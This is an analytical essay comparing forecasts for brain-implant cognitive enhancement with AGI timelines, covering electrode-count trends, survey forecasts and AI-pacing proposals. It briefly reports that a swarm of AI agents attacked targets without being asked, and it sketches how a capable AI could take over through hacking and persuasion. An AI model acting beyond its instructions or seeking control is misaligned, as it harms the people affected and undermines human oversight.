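Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, wants to give an implant to an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* quotes him describing the device: "If you're imagining saying something, we would be able to pick that up." This is the inner-speech device that Bostrom compared to a microphone. Musk's companies often miss their schedules, but if Neuralink keeps to this one, a healthy person will be able to dictate by imagining speech by 2030.

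Safety concerns could also delay the use of implants in healthy people. Within weeks of surgery, several electrode threads slipped out of the brain of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first human recipient, and he lost control of the cursor until the company changed its software to get more from the remaining threads. Neuralink says signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants and it has seen no serious adverse events related to the device. Tu (2026) reviewed the published evidence on all types of implants in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* and found small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. Tu concludes that no type of implanted BCI should yet be treated as generally safe.

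### Memory implants in people with epilepsy

The closest evidence of enhancement in humans comes from successors to the rat experiments that Bostrom described. Doctors sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures begin. These patients can volunteer for research while the electrodes are in place.

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, used this opportunity to test a memory implant. Patients saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. The researchers recorded neurons in two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus. Using the trials in which patients remembered correctly, they built a mathematical model that predicted firing in the second part from firing in the first. In later trials, while the patient was looking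 at the image, they stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted. Short-term memory improved by 37%, and recognition of the images in a later test improved by 35%.

Those are large effects, but they are relative to the same patients' performance without stimulation. Epilepsy often damages memory, so a patient could improve by a third and still remember no more than a healthy person.

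In a follow-up study, Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of content, using a fixed pattern of stimulation for each category of image. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with a little under two improvements for every decline. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the share rose to 37.9%, with more than four improvements for every decline. Nearly all of the improvement occurred in this group, and patients with intact memory gained little, so the method looks like a therapy so far.

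An implant might still improve healthy memory. The rat implant raised performance above normal, and nobody has run the equivalent test on healthy people, because no ethics board would approve deep electrodes for that purpose alone. But the patients were tested in hospital over a short period, and the tests measured memory for pictures, which a healthy person can record with a camera. An implant that improved people's memory for ideas while they were thinking about them would be harder to replace, but these experiments did not test one.

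### How many connections an enhancement needs

An electrode records from one neuron, or at best a few, so the number of electrodes limits how much of the brain's activity a device can detect or change. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, according to *Advances in Neuromodulation and Digital Brain–Spinal Cord Interfaces for Spinal Cord Injury*, while a human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons.

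A device that only has to read brain activity can work well from a small sample of it. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) explains that a few underlying patterns often account for most of the activity that matters to an animal's behaviour. In one experiment on monkeys, a decoder that used only the strongest pattern in part of the visual cortex predicted the animal's choice almost as well as one that used the whole recording. This helps to explain how 256 electrodes can be enough for fluent speech. It also means that the success of speech implants is weak evidence of how many connections it would take to improve thinking.

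The only explicit guess at that number comes from the writer tsvibt, who thinks in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that more than a million connections "would probably be needed to have a major effect on problem-solving ability". Current implants provide fewer than 10,000. He is considering electrodes and wires that would join distant areas of a single brain. About half of the human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. Because these fibres use so much space and energy, he thinks fast long-distance communication must be important for intelligence, and wires might supply more of it.

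He doesn't derive the million from anything, and he says the numbers in the same essay's table are made up. His standard is also extremely high. He wants people seven standard deviations above average, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, because he believes nobody alive can solve the philosophical problems AGI raises. An implant that made alignment researchers moderately better at their jobs might need far fewer connections. He suggests that linking two people's brains could require about a hundredth as many, which is close to what current devices offer, though he doubts the pair would think much better than they do by talking.

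The memory experiments used far fewer connections still. Bostrom, by contrast, thought that sending meanings directly from one brain to another might involve billions of neurons. Plausible targets range from dozens to billions depending on the enhancement, so the million is best treated as a rough figure for an ambitious one.

Adding electrodes also damages the brain. Markus Meister, co-author of the estimate that people think at 10 bits per second, uses the term "butcher number" for the number of neurons an implant destroys for each one it records. It is about 200 for the Utah array, a small grid of stiff needles used in many human trials, and about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a much thinner probe used mainly in animals.

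Recording a million neurons with Utah arrays would therefore destroy about 200 million, or 0.2% of the brain. Using Neuropixels would destroy 2.5 million, or 0.0025%. tsvibt argues that electrodes which kill more neurons than they record can't safely scale to millions of connections. The totals are less alarming than that suggests, at least for the thinner Neuropixels probe. But the dead neurons would all be close to the electrodes, in the areas the implant is supposed to improve, and each extra insertion could also damage a blood vessel. A device that recorded the whole brain would need a butcher number of zero.

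### The trend in neural recording

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled roughly every 7.4 years over about five decades. People often compare this growth to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Urai and colleagues added a decade of later data and found that electrode recordings had kept to the predicted trend, while optical imaging had grown faster. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) gives the same doubling time, plus or minus 0.4 years. It also warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have diversified, so a single curve leaves a lot out.

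Going from 10,000 connections to a million is a hundredfold increase, which takes

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, and 6.6 × 7.4 years ≈ 49 years.

Starting in 2026, that leads to about 2075. The answer is sensitive to where one starts and what one aims for, because each factor of ten takes about 25 years:

| Connections needed | Starting from 10,000 | Starting from Neuralink's 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 years | 49 years |
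| 1 million | 49 years | 73 years |
| 10 million | 74 years | 98 years |

Ten thousand connections is a generous starting point for implants in people, so the right-hand column is arguably more realistic. For the connection count to grow from 10,000 to a million within ten years, it would have to double every 18 months, about five times as fast as it has so far.

A curve like this is weak evidence about brain implants, though, because it tracks how many neurons scientists have recorded in research, mostly in animals. Progress has been slower on writing to neurons and on making implants that surgeons can safely leave in a person's head for years, which would make the real date later. New devices also don't always have more connections than earlier ones. Synchron's second device has fewer electrodes than its first.

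New methods could make the date earlier. Optical imaging has already outpaced the trend, but Urai and colleagues note that it sacrifices some timing precision, signal clarity or depth. Light scatters in tissue, so the method works best in small, transparent animals and near the surface of larger brains. Their forecast for recording every neuron in a mouse reflects this uncertainty, ranging from two decades to a century. On the electrode trend alone, going from 10,000 neurons to the roughly 100 million in a mouse would take 98 years.

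Ultrasound, which Merge Labs is pursuing, goes much deeper than light and needs no electrode next to each neuron, so neither the butcher number nor the electrode trend applies to it in the same way. It can ordinarily resolve details down to about a tenth of a millimetre, and a cube of cortex that size holds dozens of neurons. Researchers hope to resolve finer details with better imaging and with proteins like those that Merge Labs plans to use. They would then have to show that the proteins are safe in healthy human brains, since delivering them probably means genetically altering the neurons. Ultrasound could make the 49 years irrelevant, but nobody has used it to read thousands of individual neurons in a person, so there is no new trend to extrapolate from.

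Companies also have far more money than they did while the trend was forming. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025, and investors trading its shares valued it at up to $42 billion in the summer of 2026. Synchron was worth nearly $1 billion after its last funding round. Funding on this scale pays for custom chips, surgical robots and large trials, and will probably shorten the doubling time for devices in people. But it can't shorten follow-up studies much, and one well-funded company still had to stop its trial because of a problem with a cable. Most of the spending also goes towards products for patients, who can already benefit greatly from a few hundred electrodes.

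On balance, the trend supports a modest version of the claim that useful implants are many years away. An enhancement that depends on a million connections is unlikely before the middle of the century unless a method other than electrodes succeeds or AI speeds up the research. The trend is of little use for predicting smaller enhancements, which depend more on whether anyone knows how to produce them.

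### Knowing what to write

The fundamental problem with BCIs, according to tsvibt, is that nobody knows how to program a computer to process signals in a way that would be useful to a brain. Even with a million electrodes in a healthy brain, an engineer would still have to decide which signals to send through them. tsvibt calls BCIs "weaksauce" in a list of methods he considers too weak.

Research on animals suggests that better recordings alone won't be enough to enhance a healthy mind. Scientists can already record all the neurons at once in some small, transparent animals, including the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. After decades of work on the worm, nobody knows how to make it more intelligent. Urai and colleagues argue that making sense of such recordings requires new theory.

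Activity in larger brains is harder to interpret. In one study of mice, only about 18% of neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns the animals were looking at. Other experiments found signals all over the brain related to movement, including fidgets unrelated to the task the animal was doing, and these were often stronger than the signals related to the task. Someone who placed electrodes in a region associated with reasoning would probably find a similar mixture and would not know which neurons to stimulate.

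Optimists can answer that the software in speech implants learned from examples, without a theory of speech, and that software could perhaps learn what to write to the brain in the same way. That would require examples of successful brain activity. Card's team could show their participant a sentence, record his neurons as he tried to say it, and train the software on the pair. Hampson's team could copy the firing pattern from trials where the patient's memory had worked. This approach might extend to attention or working memory, since everyone's brain does those things well at some times and badly at others, but not to an insight that nobody has had, because there is no successful pattern to record.

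Researchers could also use trial and error, stimulating the brain in many different ways and keeping whatever improves the person's scores on hard problems. But a person can attempt perhaps a few dozen hard problems in a day, and even a thousand electrodes allow more combinations than anyone could test in a lifetime. Researchers would therefore need a good idea of where to look before they started.

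Evolution may have made the search harder. If a simple change to the brain's activity made people more intelligent without any drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. tsvibt calls this Algernon's law, and it is a reason to expect side effects from any stimulation that seems to improve thinking. He doesn't think it rules out enhancement, because engineers can use materials that never evolved in the body, such as metal wires, and people may accept drawbacks that natural selection would have weeded out, such as a brain that uses more energy.

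His own way around the programming problem is to leave out the computer. If electrodes carried signals from one area of brain tissue to another, the neurons at each end might learn to use the new link as they learned to use their natural ones, and nobody would have to understand the code. But natural synapses also send signals backwards, which may be important for learning, and electrodes wouldn't reproduce that feedback. It is also unclear how well an adult brain could adapt to millions of new connections, since it formed most of its long-distance wiring in childhood.

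## How soon advanced AI is forecast, and how the two timelines compare

Premise 4 of the lateness argument is that AI will become dangerous before enhancing implants arrive. If AI took longer, the implants could be decades away and still arrive in time. Forecasters have published many more dates for AI than for brain interfaces, but the AI dates are for different events, and the central dates in the main forecasts of 2026 range from 2028 to 2098.

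### What forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025. The group forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he gives the event an even chance, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Later in the year, the group reported slightly shorter timelines again, and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

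Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of volunteers, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another with stricter criteria. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median forecast of April 2028 this spring, which had moved to August 2028 by late July. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 in August 2025. A year later it was October 2032, hardly changed despite rapid progress in AI. The forecasters are very unsure of this date, though. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that it would fall before December 2027 and a 25% chance that it would fall after December 2041.

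Much later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

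AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the results the group published in September put the chance of this by 2042 at 50%. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the researchers gave a date of 2098.

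| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Closest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Automated AI research |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Automated AI research |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | A step before AGI |
| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2032 | AGI |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | AGI or later |
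| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | AGI |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | All occupations automatable | 2098 | None |

Predictions published since the start of October mostly give earlier dates, but are harder to use. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine forecasts in his *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would count as a miss. By Benaich's own marking, two of his ten forecasts for the previous year came true, five partly came true and three failed. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year, which gives the earliest plausible date, not the most likely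 one.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October; 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it was not trained for. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that the arrival of "AGI" has become a poor deadline to use, since about a fifth of these researchers think AGI already exists, yet people are still in charge.

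### Forecasts of other events used as deadlines

None of the forecasts in the table is about the deadline itself, the point at which better human thinking stops making a difference.

An automated coder is only one part of automated AI research, and people might still decide what it works on. Anyone who uses 2028 as the deadline therefore also has to assume that events would move very fast afterwards. The AI Futures Project expects this. It also makes a separate forecast for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI.

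Metaculus has concrete criteria for general AI. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of its question on the forecasting site Manifold, requires a single system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to make it fail. A system could pass that test without controlling anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher standard. As Lee describes it, AGI must outperform experts in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The price limit makes sense for an economic forecast, but it excludes an AI that does the same work at ten times the price, which could still be dangerous.

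High-level machine intelligence is even harder to reach, because it covers every task. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' summary of its 2023 survey objected that forecast dates for it are a poor guide to when AI could take over, since an AI could kill everyone before anybody saw a machine that did every task better than humans. The objection is sound, because an AI that was excellent at hacking, persuasion and research wouldn't need to be good at every other task to take over.

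People might also keep control for years after all these events, so a forecast of AGI gives neither an earliest nor a latest date for the deadline. It is still the best available guide, because most accounts of how people might lose control begin with AI reaching about that level.

### Why the dates are so far apart

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast by decades. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, so the date for automating all occupations should not be later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. In the AI Impacts survey it was 56 years later. The gap was even wider in the previous round, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for automating all occupations. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are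 not sure why, though they think the definitions and wording play a part. Perhaps respondents think about software when asked about tasks, but about surgeons and nurseries when asked about occupations. Whatever the reason, answers this inconsistent should not be treated as measurements.

The choice of respondents is another problem. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues and used the answers of 1,580. People at the companies building the most advanced systems were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues. If they expect faster progress, 2042 is too late as a summary of the field's views. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are especially optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would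 make the date too early.

AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before publication. Researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier with each round listed here, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. They would probably choose an earlier date again if they answered today, but the trend is a weak reason to adopt that earlier date now.

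Forecasters also attach different conditions to their dates. Those of the AI Futures Project assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes government restrictions and pauses by the companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Combining its experts' 80% with their median of 2050 gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

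or roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. (This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.) The table therefore makes the two groups look closer together than they are.

People disagree even when they answer the same question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in their experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, when asked how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% at most.

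### Early dates and late ones

The most detailed case for early dates comes from the AI Futures Project, which now estimates the arrival of the automated coder in three ways. Its favourite starts from coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers produce software with AI than without it. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today. He assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

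log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Starting in the summer of 2026, that leads to the spring of 2028.

Current uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April, while an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value. Even starting from 1.04, the calculation gives about 44 months and ends in 2030, so the conclusion depends little on current uplift. It depends more on whether growth stays exponential until no engineers are needed.

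The other two methods extrapolate the length of coding task that AI can complete and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason for slightly more confidence. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had made the calculations, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

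Recent history offers better support. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the past 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of the length of software task AI could handle already looked too cautious by early March.

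The AI Impacts survey fits the record especially poorly. Its respondents didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, but says AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

People who expect later dates can reply that benchmarks and mathematics are where AI is strongest. Todd acknowledges that forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. General human-level ability includes work where success is hard to check automatically and a system has to cope with an organisation's messy practices. Reaching that level could take much longer than the benchmarks suggest.

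FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors thought. It quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who answered a question about the bottlenecks with "Actually making it work." In the Cybernews survey, 52% of researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough. The timing of a breakthrough is hard to predict, and one could still come soon.

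Lifland now believes that 2030, his cautious forecast for a superhuman coder, was a better guess than the December 2028 date from his own group's model. He had chosen the later date to allow for problems he might not have thought of. The group estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, which is still remarkably fast for a scenario many people dismissed. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, does not give a single forecast. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), it treats a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible up to 2030.

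The forecasting record is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than 2047 or 2050, because the people who gave those dates expected nearly every advance that can now be checked to come later than it did. It is a weaker reason to expect the deadline by 2030, because no very capable AI has yet become one that people can't control, so nobody has a record of predicting how long that takes.

### People who have dated both

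No survey or forecasting question seems to have asked the same people to predict when advanced AI and brain interfaces for enhancement will each arrive. There are only guesses by individuals, most of them made in passing.

The clearest comparison of the two timelines appears in *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. It argues that humans will have no good future unless they become superintelligent themselves, and that they must do so before they lose control. It estimates that people will be able to upgrade their minds in about 15 years, with "very big error bars", but will lose control in about six, with AGI arriving in three or four years and control lost two or three years after that. Counting from 2023, control would end around 2029 and the upgrade would arrive around 2038. The post concludes that the upgrade is on course to come nine years too late, and that more of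 those who care about AI safety should work on brain interfaces.

The replies mostly accepted that brain upgrades were in a race with AI but disputed the 15-year estimate. One reader put the chance of an upgrade that soon at "essentially zero". The reader argued that no method exists for reliably making chimpanzees much more intelligent, and that even if one did, adapting it for people and getting it through ethical review and trials would probably take 15 years. With radical breakthroughs and much looser medical rules, the upgrade might take 30 years. But the reader expected that in nearly all scenarios with such fast progress, superintelligence would already have arrived without killing everyone.

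Another reader changed careers as their forecasts changed. They began a doctorate in neuroscience to work on brain interfaces and genetic enhancement when they thought AGI was 80 to 100 years away and hoped that substantial enhancement might take 15 to 30. A few years in, having seen how many obstacles academic research puts in the way of enhancing people beyond the normal range, they revised their estimate for enhancement to 50 to 75 years. Their estimate for AGI had meanwhile fallen, so they left to study machine learning. By the time they were working on AI safety full time, it had fallen further, to one to five years. They thought that delaying the loss of control was easier than speeding up enhancement, and that a delay of about 20 years was needed. By their own figures, 20 years would not be enough for enhancement unless the research also went much faster.

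Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the future, gave no date in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (Shulman, 2023). He accepted that enhancement could help with alignment if enough people had it before AGI, but thought people "probably won't get very much" out of the available methods by then. He was particularly doubtful about brain interfaces for adults, since much of the difference in ability between people arises while the brain is developing.

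A more recent estimate comes from *not prosthetics*, a 2026 LessWrong post by someone who wants enhancing implants and is frustrated that companies aren't building them. The post surveys the industry and finds that only Merge Labs is pursuing roughly the right goal. It puts Merge's technology at least a decade away "with massive AI uplift", or 30 years away without it, and predicts that interfaces that work from outside the skull won't exist before superintelligence does.

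| Estimate | Interface | AI |
|---|---|---|
| *We have to Upgrade*, 2023 | About 2038 | AGI 2026–27, loss of control about 2029 |
| Reply from a sceptical reader | 2053 at the earliest | No date |
| Reply from the former neuroscientist | 2073–2098 | AGI 2024–2028 |
| *not prosthetics*, 2026 | From 2036 with great help from AI, about 2056 without | No date |

The years in the table come from adding each estimate to the year its author gave it. Everyone who dated both put AI first, by at least nine years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a few people on one forum where early dates for AI are common, and the earliest AGI dates in the table have already passed or are about to. Their dates for interfaces deserve a little more weight, because three of these four people were hoping for enhancement or had once planned a career around it, so they had no reason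 to exaggerate how long it would take. Musk's 2017 prediction for people with no disability looks very unlikely to come true by its 2027 deadline, while Naam's 2017 guess of 50 years is still possible.

People often claim that experts agree AGI will arrive before good brain-computer interfaces. In a discussion under *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that "the general consensus" was that neither mind uploading nor good brain interfaces would precede AGI, then added, "I wish I had citations ready to hand." Such citations may not exist. The opinion is common among people who write about AI risk, but nobody has polled them on it, and neuroscientists and engineers who build implants might answer differently. The claim that AGI will come first therefore has to be supported by evidence about each technology.

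### How fast implants would have to improve

The long-run trend in neural recording, a doubling about every 7.4 years, would take electrodes from ten thousand connections to a million in about 2075. The trend can also be turned around, by choosing a deadline and asking how fast the count would have to double to meet it. To reach a million by 2035, for example, it would need

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings in 9 years, or one about every 16 months.

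| Year by which implants have a million connections | Doubling time from 10,000 in 2026 | Doubling time from Neuralink's 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2035 | 16 months | 11 months |
| 2040 | 25 months | 17 months |
| 2050 | 43 months | 29 months |

Electrode counts would have to grow twice as fast as they have for half a century to meet even the latest date in the table, when the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI. To meet the 2035 date, they would have to grow more than five times as fast. This may be possible, since chips improved at nearly that rate for decades once an industry formed around them. But unlike chips, electrodes have to heal into living tissue, and each new generation needs years of follow-up in patients before it can go on sale.

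A million connections may also be too few. *not prosthetics* argues that every interesting form of enhancement, such as expanding working memory, would need "a few hundred million connections". Like tsvibt's million, this figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. The post describes a device with several fibre-optic cables, an external power supply and probably a pump moving coolant between the skull and a radiator. Its author would be very surprised if regulators approved it.

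If the target is 300 million connections, a device that starts with ten thousand needs about 15 more doublings, which would take 110 years on the historical trend. To finish in the 30 years that the post allows without help from AI, the number of connections would have to double every two years, the pace of Moore's law. To finish in ten years, it would have to double every eight months. The post's optimistic estimate therefore assumes either extremely rapid growth or a technology that doesn't need an electrode for each neuron.

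The required doubling time applies only to enhancements that need many connections, and not to any that a few hundred well-placed electrodes could provide.

### The chance of arriving in time

Comparing central dates can mislead, because both technologies could arrive much earlier or later than expected. Even if AI is most likely to arrive first, an interface would still be in time if AI took unusually long. A small example shows how to account for this, using illustrative numbers that no forecaster has endorsed.

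Suppose the deadline will fall in 2030, 2040 or 2055, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. Suppose also that the chance of a useful interface being ready by each of those dates is 1%, 10% and 35%, where "ready" means that the right people have it early enough to put their advantage to use. The chance that it arrives in time is then

(0.40 × 0.01) + (0.30 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.35) = 0.004 + 0.030 + 0.105 ≈ 14%.

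Three quarters of that total comes from the 2055 deadline. The early deadline is the most likely of the three but contributes almost nothing. On these numbers, the hope that brain interfaces will help with AI risk depends mostly on AI arriving late.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the three AI deadlines. If they are 80%, 15% and 5%, the interface has about a 4% chance of arriving in time. That is a very confident view of AI, since Halstead gives only a 60% chance of an automated coder by the start of 2030, and the deadline would presumably come later than that. If the probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%, which are closer to the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the chance rises to about 24%.

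The interface's chances of being ready are at least as uncertain, and they depend on what counts as useful. Musk's plan needs millions of users, so its chances should be lower than those in the example, while an implant that sharpened the attention of a few hundred researchers should have higher chances. The next table repeats the calculation for a harder target, with chances of 0.1%, 2% and 10% of being ready by the three dates, and for an easier one, with chances of 5%, 25% and 65%.

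| Chances of a deadline in 2030, 2040 and 2055 | Harder target | Original example | Easier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 4% | 14% | 29% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 7% | 24% | 47% |

These figures assume that the speed of AI progress and the speed of brain research are unrelated. If fast AI progress also sped up neuroscience, brain-computer interfaces would be more likely to be ready by an early deadline, and the figures in the top row would be higher.

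The result depends most on how likely a late deadline is. Someone who is confident in a deadline around 2030 can accept the lateness argument without knowing much about implants, because even the easier target has only about a one-in-nine chance of being met in time. Someone who thinks 2055 is more likely than not has to study the implants, because the chance of meeting the deadline could be anywhere from 7% to nearly 50%. All nine results are below half, so the argument's conclusion that an interface will "probably" be too late holds on any of these assumptions. But "probably" covers both a 53% and a 99% chance of being late, which would justify very different decisions.

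## Whether the order could change

The dates for AI and brain interfaces both depend on people's decisions. Companies and governments can slow AI down, while more funding, looser rules and AI itself can speed up work on interfaces. Premise 5 of the lateness argument is that none of this is likely to put interfaces first. The few people who have guessed both dates put interfaces at least nine years after AI.

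### Slowing AI by weeks and months

In 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Sam Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, did not sign it, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

By July 2026, many people in the AI industry wanted at least the option of slowing down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's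 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

In September, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He thought extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Since then, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

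The slowdowns so far have been much shorter than a year. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, Fortune reported, though suspending a finished model doesn't stop a company from developing the next one.

Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. He recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix over 18,000 security problems.

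A day later, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* how much these measures would delay very capable AI. For the waiting periods, he estimated the delay in reaching an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work, and for the postponed training run, the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The last column of the table compares each delay with a nine-year gap.

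| Measure | Median delay | Share of a nine-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days | Under 0.1% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | About 1% |
| 60–90 day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 3–5% |
| Amodei's hope, not a forecast by Lifland | 1–2 years | 11–22% |

Postponing the training run hardly matters because the company's other research continues. The waiting periods matter more because they apply to every new model. Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. For the longer waiting period, he generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

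Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading the second he revised the lower speed to 85. Even if AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, which he considers optimistic, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

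The earlier numerical example, with possible deadlines in 2030, 2040 and 2055, gave a useful interface a 14% chance of being ready in time. The next table shows how much that chance would improve if all three deadlines moved back by the same amount. This assumes that the interface's chance of being ready keeps rising steadily between and after the original dates.

| Delay to every deadline | Chance that an interface is in time |
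|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| 2 years | 17% |
| 10 years | 28% |
| 20 years | 44% |

An extra year or two could therefore help alignment research a lot while barely changing the case for brain interfaces.

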